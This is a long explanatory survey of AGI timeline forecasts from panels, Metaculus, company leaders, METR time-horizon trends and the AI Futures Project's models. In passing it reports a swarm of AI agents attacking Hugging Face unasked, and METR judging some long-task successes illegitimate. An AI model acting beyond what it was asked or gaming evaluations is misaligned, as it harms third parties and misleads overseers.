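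Hadshar and the institute report that the median superforecaster gave a 2.75% chance that world output would pass the 115% test by 2100, and the median expert gave 19%. Smaller groups of the same forecasters thought AGI far more likely. The superforecasters gave a 74.8% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm its existence by 2100, and the experts gave 85%.

The low estimates were also inconsistent. In the follow-up survey, superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance and experts a 16% chance when asked about "transformative AI" by 2070. When the institute asked whether output would pass the same threshold by 2100, they gave 3% and 10%. The 2100 figures should be at least as high, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. Equal numbers of people answered each version, so a change of respondents probably doesn't explain the difference. The words "transformative AI" seem to have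 raised the estimates more than the 30 extra years did.

One team traced its members' disagreement over when AGI would arrive to how far back they looked. Those who extrapolated from the impressive models of the previous year or two expected AGI within about a decade, while others looked at 75 years of AI research and saw a long series of failed optimistic predictions. Other forecasters disagreed over whether AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough or just larger versions of existing systems.

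Forecasters with good records also disagreed. In January 2023 Samotsvety, a group of superforecasters who had studied AI more closely than those in the tournament, gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030. The tournament's superforecasters had given about 1% three months earlier. Samotsvety used a different test for AGI, based on a demanding conversation with expert judges, and ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts. Neither difference seems large enough to explain a gap of 30 percentage points unless the groups also differed in outlook.

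### Metaculus

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus and revise their answers at any time. Its forecasts therefore follow the news closely, but a change in the median may come from new participants as well as from existing ones changing their minds.

The best-known AGI question on the site asks when the first general AI system will arrive. The system has to meet four conditions, one of which requires general robotic abilities. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that this definition may be too strict, because robotics lags behind other AI and a system could transform office work or science without it. It adds that the definition may also be too lenient, because it doesn't test whether a system can pursue long projects or produce new scientific ideas. A system might pass and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

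Metaculus also has an easier question about "weakly general" AI. The table shows how the median forecasts for both questions have changed. The values for 2020, 2025 and February 2026 come from 80,000 Hours, those for October 2022 from Hadshar, and those for July 2026 from Metaculus's list of AGI questions on 26 July.

| Date of reading | Median for the first general AI system | Median for weakly general AI |
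|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 50 years away | – |
| October 2022 | 2040 | 2028 |
| Early 2025 | about 2031 | – |
| February 2026 | 2033 | – |
| July 2026 | October 2032 | August 2028 |

The median date for the harder question moved about 30 years earlier between 2020 and October 2022, so most of the change came before ChatGPT. It had moved another nine years earlier by the start of 2025, but over the next twelve months it shifted to a date two years later. The median for the easier question was in 2028 in two readings taken almost four years apart. By July 2026, about 1,900 people had answered the harder question and about 1,800 the easier one. In February, forecasters gave a 25% chance that the first general AI system would arrive by 2029.

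80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus users may be unusually interested in AI, and the 2022 forecasts offer some support. On the day the tournament closed, the Metaculus median for the harder question was 2040, while the tournament's superforecasters gave 2060 for their own four-part test. The Metaculus date was 20 years earlier even though its test should be harder to pass. 80,000 Hours treats the two definitions as the same, but the tournament's version included an Atari game and no robotics.

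### How the forecasts have fared

None of the AGI questions has resolved, so evidence about accuracy comes from shorter-term forecasts, mostly of test scores. Forecasters have tended to underestimate progress on these. In a paper of September 2025, the institute found that both superforecasters and specialists in the 2022 tournament had done so on three benchmarks, which tested mathematics, general knowledge and understanding of long texts. AI researchers also underestimated progress. According to 80,000 Hours, those surveyed by AI Impacts in 2022 did not expect AI to write simple Python code until about 2027, although it could arguably do so in 2023.

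One LEAP forecast has already missed by a wide margin. In Wave 4, which closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI model would solve 14% of the hardest problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's set of problems. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A reader commented on its post that the set had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five and the leading earlier models had solved three between them. The result warrants some caution because two more correct answers on such a small set add 13 percentage points.

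Something similar happened during Wave 8. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 an AI model would complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the research organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The forecast had almost come true with more than seven months left.

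Forecasting itself has become a test of the panel. The institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions about real events. It measures accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. A lower score is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best language model 0.101, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*

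In Wave 5, published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score by 2028. The experts' median was 2030 and the public's was 2033. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best AI systems had probably drawn level by July 2026. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction platforms, which tend to need more judgement than questions from statistical series. But the margins of error overlap, so the result shows only rough equality.

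Good Judgment, the company that maintains the pool of superforecasters and sells their forecasts, disputes the comparison. Its main objection, set out in *Not So Fast*, is that the human score comes from a single exercise in 2024. AI systems now answer different questions, and the institute adjusts statistically for their difficulty. The institute acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), many panellists had expected an early AI win for reasons that have little to do with judgement, including the many questions on weather, sport and finance, and the chance that one of many competing systems would eventually get lucky.

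These results give some reason to suspect that the panel's capability dates are too late, but they don't show by how much. Reaching a test score years ahead of a forecast doesn't necessarily bring AGI forward by as many years, because LiveCodeBench Pro covers only programming, while the panel's AGI test covers every mainly non-physical occupation. The superforecasters may also have adjusted already. In 2022 they were far more doubtful about AGI than the experts, and in the first LEAP surveys they still expected slightly less progress. But by Wave 8 their median dates were earlier than the experts' for both AGI and AI that can complete eight-hour software tasks.

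The misses are much weaker evidence about when people will use AI or when output will grow. A programming score depends on what the best model can do, while the share of work hours that AI assists depends on decisions by millions of employers and workers. The panel's forecast that AI will assist 18% of American work hours can't be checked until 2030.

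## Predictions by named individuals

People who forecast publicly under their own names usually explain their reasoning, which a panel's median doesn't show. Many have been forecasting long enough for others to check their earlier predictions. They are a poor sample of expert opinion, because journalists and podcasters seek out striking views, and several of the people they quote most often run companies that sell AI.

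Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, forecasts when what he calls "powerful AI" will arrive. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, defines it as AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do at a computer, works alone on tasks lasting days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He wrote there that it could be one to two years away but might take considerably longer. In February, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he saw a 90% chance of it within ten years and had a "50/50" hunch that it would take one to three.

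The statements below come from the 80,000 Hours article *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, updated in October 2026. They are by Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the programmer Andrej Karpathy and the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun. The article's author also gives a forecast.

| Who | When stated | What was predicted | Date or probability | Capability or use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
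| Amodei | February 2026 | Powerful AI | About 50% within one to three years, 90% within ten | Capability |
| Amodei | February 2026 | AI revenue in the trillions of dollars | One to five years after powerful AI | Wide use |
| Amodei | 2025, defended January 2026 | AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs | Within one to five years | Effects on work |
| Altman | July 2026 | "We are, like, in the singularity now" | Already | Unclear |
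| Hassabis | June 2026 | AGI | "A few years" | Capability |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | AI agents that really work | About a decade | Capability |
| LeCun | By October 2026 | AGI | "Several years" | Capability |
| Patel | February 2026 | Huge changes to the world, which he doubts will come until AI can learn on the job | No date | Both |
| Author at 80,000 Hours | October 2026 | AGI | Over 50% by 2035 | Capability |

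Amodei's test is harder to pass than the LEAP panel's 90th-percentile test for AGI. Yet he gives about an even chance that AI will pass it by early 2029, while the panel's answers imply roughly a 20% chance that AI will pass the easier test by 2039. The different definitions can't explain this gap, because the harder test should be passed later.

Amodei attributes about half of the 10% chance that he is wrong about the next decade to shocks such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys its chip factories. He attributes the rest to the difficulty of training AI on work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. Developers can train a model on mathematics or code by rewarding answers that a computer verifies, but no computer can quickly verify that a novel is good. A writer at 80,000 Hours considers this the strongest argument against AGI by 2030, because AI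 might master well-defined tasks while remaining poor at the long, messy projects that fill most office jobs. Amodei replies that skills learned on checkable tasks already carry over to other work, and the date of AGI depends heavily on how far they do.

Hassabis brought his forecast forward sharply and has hardly moved it since. In autumn 2024 he said AGI could come in as little as ten years, or about 2034. By January 2025 he thought it was probably three to five years away, or 2028 to 2030. His later forecast of "a few years", counted from June 2026, gives about the same dates.

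### Does slow uptake show missing capability?

Amodei and Patel disagree about why AI has not already changed more work. Patel argues that if AI could do people's jobs, companies would adopt it more easily than they hire people. An employer takes a risk on someone it barely knows and then waits months for that person to become useful, yet employers still pay people more than $50 trillion in wages. An AI system can read a company's messages and files in minutes, and the company can copy a model it has already vetted. Patel therefore dismisses slow diffusion as "cope", an excuse for models that can't yet do the work.

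Amodei expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, and describes the process as "extremely fast, but not instant". A large company has to put a new tool through legal, security and compliance checks, and its leaders have to justify the cost and explain the plan to the managers below them. His example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which start-ups adopt many months before large companies do, although it is equally easy for both to install.

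Both groups are buying the same product, so the difference between them is good evidence that organisations cause some of the delay. But the delay is a matter of months, among companies that already employ programmers, so it is weak evidence of how long a hospital or a tax office would take.

Patel has tried for years to use language models for simple text tasks, such as choosing the best clips from a transcript, but he still hires people to do them. He runs a small operation and wants the tools to work, so few of the obstacles Amodei describes apply to him. The models do what he calls a seven-out-of-ten job and, unlike an employee, don't improve with his feedback.

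The experience of Ken Griffin, who runs one of the world's largest hedge funds, also supports Patel's view. According to 80,000 Hours, Griffin complained in January 2026 that AI analysis was insightful for a few sentences and "garbage" after that. By May he said agents were doing in hours or days what had taken people with advanced degrees weeks or months. The fund's approval procedures probably changed little in that time, while the models improved. This is only one executive's impression, but it suggests that the models' limited capabilities had been holding back their use.

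Amodei accepts part of the argument. He told Patel that AI was not yet "basically at AGI" and that unreliable computer use was one of the things blocking deployment. He recalled scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, rising from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in fifteen months. Weaknesses in the models and compliance checks therefore both seem to slow deployment. Better models would remove some of the present delay but not the compliance checks, so low use today is a poor guide to how long deployment would lag behind powerful AI.

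AI use could also rise abruptly. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a 20-step task, such as finding and booking a hotel. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task in about 12% of attempts. At 99% per step, it completes about 82%. A modest gain in reliability can therefore make a useless product useful, so slow uptake before that point doesn't imply slow uptake afterwards.

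The two men also disagree about whether AI needs to learn on the job. Amodei thinks that broad training, combined with the ability to read very long documents, may be enough to produce most of the economic effect. He sees a good chance that developers will also solve on-the-job learning by early 2028. Patel points out that programming suits current models because the code contains most of what a newcomer needs to know, and few other jobs have such a record.

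They also read the evidence on productivity differently. Patel cited a trial in which experienced developers felt faster with AI but got about 20% less done. Amodei replied that the gains inside Anthropic were unmistakable, and estimated that coding models sped up its work by 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. He argued that commercial pressure leaves the company no time for tools that only feel productive. But the developers in the trial were also sure they had sped up, so such confidence is not conclusive evidence.

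### What Amodei's spending implies

Revenue is better evidence of fast diffusion. Amodei says Anthropic's annual revenue reached about $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. 80,000 Hours puts the revenue of all the leading AI developers at around $100 billion a year by autumn 2026. That is still equal to less than 0.1% of world output.

Patel asked why Anthropic didn't buy far more computing power if it expected machines worth trillions of dollars within a few years. Amodei answered that a company has to order data centres one or two years ahead. If Anthropic committed to $1 trillion of computing a year from the end of 2027 and earned only $800 billion, he said, it would go bankrupt. He was fairly confident about when the technology would arrive but much less sure when customers would pay for it. Trillions in revenue might come one or two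 years after powerful AI, or even five, although he doubted it would take that long.

Adding this lag to his hunch about powerful AI gives a range of early 2028 to early 2034 for wide use. He comes no closer than this to giving a date for it, and the range is three times as wide as his range for the capability. His caution would hurt Anthropic if he is wrong, so it is more informative than a remark in an interview.

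Amodei makes a similar allowance in his forecast about entry-level jobs. He expects powerful AI in much less than five years, but says he gave a range of one to five years for jobs because some industries will adopt AI slowly. His wording is loose, since in the same essay he writes both of AI "displacing" half of these jobs and of half being "disrupted". A job that changes a great deal but still exists would count only as disrupted. He also says only that AI "could" displace them, so a smaller loss by 2030 would not strictly prove him wrong.

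### Poorer countries

Of the forecasters in the table, only Amodei separates rich countries from the rest, and he doesn't give separate dates for the two. He told Patel that markets in the developed world work well enough to deliver a clearly superior product even when regulators are slow. He called the developing world "the bigger worry", because markets there often don't function and people may miss out on cures that already exist.

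Amodei's example of slow spread is polio, which health workers are still trying to eradicate from remote parts of Africa decades after a vaccine was invented. He describes this as the hardest case and expects most uses of AI to spread more easily. That is plausible for software, which doesn't need refrigeration or trained vaccinators, though it does need electricity, an internet connection and someone able to pay. Amodei says Anthropic is working with philanthropists and groups that deliver medicine in sub-Saharan Africa, India and Latin America, because he doesn't expect the benefits to reach those places without help.

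In the section on poverty in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei distinguished developing a cure from eradicating a disease, and noted that many existing technologies have yet to reach the whole world. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* describes a different gap, in which wealth becomes concentrated in Silicon Valley and the region runs at a different speed from everywhere else. In that scenario, most of the rich world would also fall behind.

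### The call for a slower pace

Amodei's forecasts have always depended on continued technical progress. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that powerful AI was likely if existing trends held for "only a year or two longer". In September he asked the industry to slow down, which added a political condition to his forecast.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for limiting the pace of AI development. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace, and that governments then seek a global agreement. He thought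 even "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Hassabis and Elon Musk also supported the proposal, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, but President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold China back.

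On 30 November, Amodei (2026) called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and asked for legislation instead. He proposed, among other measures, a waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days, during which a developer may not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Developers could continue AI work with older models, so the rule would slow the feedback from one generation of models to the next without stopping development.

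Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a model built by his forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, to estimate how much the rule would delay AI milestones. If the rule took effect in January 2027 and covered every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has said it will try a 14-day wait, which would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four if developers kept to it throughout. These figures are medians of very uncertain estimates. Lifland thinks the danger calls for many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

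On these estimates, the waiting period would hardly change the forecasts in the table, and a five-month delay would not explain why powerful AI had failed to arrive by 2032. The "extra year or two" would matter more, moving Amodei's own range from 2027–2029 to 2028–2031. It is doubtful that the industry will slow down by that much. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that AI companies have not given outside evaluators all the access they promised, even though that was the easiest of the three steps.

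Companies could also keep adopting existing models if progress at the frontier slowed. If they used the extra time to rewrite procedures and train staff, the capability date would be later but the deployment lag would be shorter, so the date of wide use might change less than either.

### Incentives and earlier predictions

Company leaders have reasons to predict rapid progress. 80,000 Hours says that they need to raise money and that people who doubt AI rarely end up running AI companies. It also says that they see new models before anyone else and have been among the most accurate forecasters of recent progress. It guesses that their forecasts are too early by perhaps a few years. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. Some readers took the essay as marketing for the sale, but the limits he proposed would also bind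 Anthropic.

Forecasters can have incentives other than money. Amodei told Patel that he wrote *The Adolescence of Technology* so that policymakers would act sooner. Someone trying to raise an alarm has reason to emphasise the early end of a range, even if the forecast is sincere.

Amodei's older predictions have a mixed record. In 2023 he told Patel that within about three years people would struggle to distinguish an AI system from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel agrees that this came true, but he had assumed such a system would also automate much white-collar work, and it did not.

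In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. He says this happened "at least at some places", including Anthropic. That claim is narrower than the prediction as he restated it to Patel. In June 2026 he claimed only that AI wrote "most of the code" at major AI companies. He complains that people took him to mean that companies would need 90% fewer programmers. He says AI could write every line of code while people still tested it, set up the systems it runs on and decided what to build.

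Dario Amodei's forecast of powerful AI slipped by about a year over sixteen months. His hunch in *Machines of Loving Grace* was 2026 or perhaps 2027, and he now says he would not be surprised to be wrong by a year or two. In a February 2026 interview, his hunch was 2027 to 2029. He also put the chance of powerful AI within ten years at 90%, and later in the interview at "99%, 95%". The chance that it doesn't arrive by then is therefore between 1% and 10%, a wide range for a forecast meant to guide policy.

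Sceptics have made clearer mistakes about capability. In 2022 LeCun argued that a language model, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains it. Within months GPT-3.5 could answer a question about this with some consistency, and GPT-4 answered it easily. No conversation could have tested LeCun's claim if, as he might reply, a correct answer does not show an understanding of physics.

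In October 2025 Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" that would take a decade to fix. Two months later he tried newer ones and wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. 80,000 Hours presents this as a reversal. He clearly changed his mind about programming, but he didn't give a new date for agents that can do other kinds of work.

Even people who expect rapid progress have underestimated it. In August 2025 the author at 80,000 Hours forecast that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had solved nearly all of them by September 2026. The same author chose the LeCun and Karpathy examples to show that betting against AI is risky, so they aren't evidence of how often sceptics are right.

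Altman's record is harder to assess because his statements contain little that can be checked. In January 2025 he said he was "confident we know how to build AGI" but gave no date. He has also claimed that the singularity has begun, which does give a date, but "singularity" usually refers to runaway technological change, and there is no agreed test for it.

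## Extrapolations and models of AI capability

To extrapolate, a forecaster chooses a measure of AI progress, estimates how fast it is growing, and continues the trend to a level that matters for work. Anyone can recompute the result, which isn't possible with a chief executive's intuition. The dates still differ by years because forecasters choose different measures and levels and disagree about how much AI will speed up its own development.

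### How METR measures a time horizon

METR tracks progress by the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt more than a hundred tasks, and for most tasks it averages the times of those who succeed. It then has an AI model attempt each task six times and checks the runs for cheating. Finally, it fits a curve for that model:

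log-odds of success = *a* − *b* × log₂(task length)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. They are zero when the chance of success is 50%, so the 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses zero. An 80% chance of success corresponds to log-odds of 1.39, which the model reaches only on shorter tasks.

A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean it has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

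METR estimates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gave a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, with signs of faster growth since 2024. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. In March, METR corrected an error in its measurements, so the 89-day figure is approximate. In June, Anthropic gave a doubling time of roughly four months in *When AI builds itself*.

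On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. It also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Few of those tasks take people longer than that, so METR can't easily distinguish a 20-hour horizon from a 60-hour one.

The uncertainty is already large below 16 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a METR risk report estimated the 50% horizon of the best public models in early 2026 at about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 61 hours, which spans 3.6 doublings. METR's reviewers also judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate, which suggests the longest horizons are somewhat inflated.

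### From 16 hours to a working month

A person who works 2,000 hours a year works about 167 hours a month. Going from a 16-hour horizon to a 167-hour one takes log₂(167 ÷ 16), or 3.4 doublings. Starting from the 80% horizon of 3.1 hours takes 5.8 doublings. The projections in the table start from May 2026.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
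|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50% success | 3.4 | 10 months (March 2027) | 14 months (July 2027) | 24 months (May 2028) |
| 3.1 hours at 80% success | 5.8 | 17 months (October 2027) | 23 months (April 2028) | 40 months (September 2029) |

The dates span two and a half years, even though every row and column uses METR's measure and the same target. The fastest column is open to doubt. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, argued that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once a sizable share of spending on computing power went to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The post still suggested that, at the current rate, AGI was about three years away.

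These calculations also assume that a trend measured on well-defined tasks will hold for messier work. METR's tasks are self-contained, with instructions and a result that a computer can score, while most jobs depend on other people, unwritten knowledge and changing goals. METR therefore compares its task lengths to the time a new hire or freelance contractor would need, rather than an employee who knows the project. It found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they did much worse when people judged their work as a whole than when it was scored automatically.

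METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, such as self-driving and computer use, although much of the data was less reliable. METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. A field whose horizon is a hundredth of software's is 6.6 doublings behind. It would reach any given horizon about 27 months later if horizons double every four months, and almost four years later if they double every seven.

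A horizon of one working month would thus be a striking result in software, but it wouldn't mean that AGI had arrived. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* made this objection in 2025, when many readers took METR's first trend line as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years. The trend has since become steeper, which brings forward the projected date for a one-month horizon in software, but the objection still applies.

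### Thousands of ordinary tasks

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study by the MIT FutureTech research group, covers a much wider range of work. Its data include 41 AI models and 6,648 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation. Each task has a substantial text component, and GPT-4 estimated that a language model could cut the time needed for it by at least 10%.

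People with experience of the job rated each answer from 1 to 9. A 7 means a manager would accept the work without edits as minimally sufficient, an 8 means the work matches an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better. Averaged over all the models, old and new, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9.

Task length had a surprisingly small effect. Making a task ten times as long reduced the chance of a sufficient answer by about 6.6 percentage points. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

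Mertens and colleagues project that, if that pace continues, the best models will complete most of these tasks at a minimally sufficient level by 2030, with a success rate of 88% to 97% depending on task length. The projected rates are 85% to 96% for work of average worker quality and 78% to 91% for better work. They estimate that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. With a halving time of 2.5 years, the 30% failure rate of autumn 2025 would fall to 15% in early 2028 and 7.5% in autumn 2030, a success rate of 92.5%.

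The study also shows why a short doubling time need not mean sudden change at work. Over about 15 months, a worker with a 90-minute task would have seen the AI's success rate rise only from 60% to 70%. That rise adds 0.44 to the log-odds of success, while making a task ten times as long lowers them by about 0.27. The newer models should therefore match the older models' success rate on tasks roughly 40 times as long, which is more than five doublings. Mertens and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 2.7 months, shorter than any in the table above.

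Mertens and colleagues call their projection an upper bound, because growth in computing power or improvements in algorithms may slow. The projection leaves out purely physical work. The raters also judged separate written tasks, while an employee has to work out what needs doing, combine the results and notice when something has gone wrong. Even at a 95% success rate, somebody must catch the one answer in 20 that fails. The projection therefore estimates when AI could do most text-based tasks in American occupations, which is much less than automating those occupations.

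### How the AI Futures Project turns measures into dates

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecasting group, focuses on the automation of AI research itself. It defines three milestones by what a leading AI company could do:

- an Automated Coder, for which the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding;
- a Superhuman AI Researcher, which the company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI;
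- Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

The group's model is based on effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI system, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The forecasters first estimate how much effective compute training an Automated Coder would take. They then project when a company will have that much, accounting for AI's help with the research in the meantime.

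They originally set the requirement by choosing the METR time horizon that an Automated Coder would have and estimating how much effective compute it would take to reach it. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in this method. Nobody knows which horizon is enough, or whether any finite horizon would be. Requiring a horizon of ten working years instead of one working month adds 6.9 doublings, or 28 months at a four-month doubling time. Forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling takes less effective compute than the one before, and the answer can change the forecast date a great deal.

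In August 2026 the group added two other methods. Its preferred method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the forecasters track the uplift minus 1 and estimate how quickly that excess doubles. For example, if AI now makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the excess doubles every six months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 5, then the excess must grow from 0.5 to 4. That takes three doublings, or 18 months.

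The result depends on the present uplift, and estimates of it vary. *My picture of the present in AI* put it at 1.4 at the start of 2026 and about 1.6 later at OpenAI and Anthropic. Kwa (2026) used Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and concluded that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He noted that others at METR disagreed. In a survey of AI users, METR (2026) separated gains in speed from gains in value, because people with a fast tool also take on tasks that weren't worth doing before.

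The other new method uses AI companies' revenue to set the requirement for an Automated Coder. Revenue reflects how useful customers find AI, but it also depends on prices and on how quickly businesses adopt AI, so it measures deployment as well as capability.

After running the model, each forecaster adjusts the result for whatever the model leaves out. The published dates have moved in both directions since the group's scenario *AI 2027* came out in April 2025:

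| Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | In the scenario, AI automates coding and becomes superintelligent during 2027 |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Kokotajlo says "around 2030"; the new model gives 2034 for superintelligence |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder is mid-2028, moved forward from late 2029 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 |
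| November 2026 | All the group's forecasters think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 |

The rows refer to different milestones, so they show the direction of change better than its size. The date in the first row was also earlier than the forecasters themselves expected. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Their medians were later by the time they published, as Kokotajlo acknowledged in a post reported in The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 by January 2026.

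The forecasts began to move earlier again with the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They moved only slightly in August but changed a lot in November, after new evidence about how much AI was speeding up its own development.

### The feedback loop

AI that helps with AI research can produce better AI, which then helps more. Economists have a standard equation for research that can describe this loop. If *A* is the quality of AI software and *R* is research effort, then

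growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*^λ ÷ *A*^β

Here *c* is a constant, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly further improvements become harder to find. While people do the research, *R* grows only as companies hire more researchers. Once AI does all of it, better software also increases research effort. If the stock of computer chips is fixed and *R* is proportional to *A*, the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(λ − β).

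Whether progress speeds up or slows down then depends on which exponent is larger. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by 15%, so progress keeps accelerating. Forecasters call this a software-only singularity. If the values are reversed, each doubling lowers the growth rate by 13%, and progress slows even though AI does all the research.

Other models add money and hardware to this loop. Tom Davidson's takeoff model, published at Open Philanthropy in 2023, and GATE, which the research institute Epoch AI published in 2025, both link investment in AI to automation and economic growth. In simplified form, they share three relationships:

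effective compute = physical computing power × efficiency of algorithms

share of tasks AI can do = a rising function of effective compute

output = (Σ *w*ᵢ *x*ᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

In the last equation, *x*ᵢ is the amount of work that people or machines put into task *i*, *w*ᵢ is the task's weight, and ρ determines how easily one task can substitute for another. Investment pays for computing power and research, which raise effective compute. AI then automates more tasks, and the resulting growth in output allows more investment. AI also automates research into chips and algorithms, which creates a second feedback loop. Investors in GATE anticipate automation, so they spend more before it happens.

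In Davidson's model, the date of full automation depends most on the effective compute needed to automate every task. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a requirement a thousand times higher delays full automation by three years. The model also depends heavily on the gap between the compute needed to automate the first 20% of cognitive tasks and the compute needed to automate all of them. If the gap is small, full automation follows soon after AI becomes commercially important.

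The value of ρ determines how much the remaining human work holds back the rest. When ρ is strongly negative, tasks can't replace one another, and the slowest one limits the speed of the whole project. If AI does 90% of a research project instantly but people still do the other 10% at their usual speed, the project goes ten times as fast, and improving the automated part can't speed it up further. Once no human tasks remain, the returns to research, λ and β, determine whether the loop speeds up or fades.

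### Is AI research already accelerating?

Until late 2026, the evidence came mostly from public AI models and company surveys, and it was weak. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought it was too early to tell. Claude Mythos Preview was a single data point, and an unusually large increase in computing power might have explained its results. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small.

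METR then spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. In a report of 5 November 2026, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times plausible.

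The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores. Since October 2025 that index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, Todd's main alternative explanation, was not the cause. It guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

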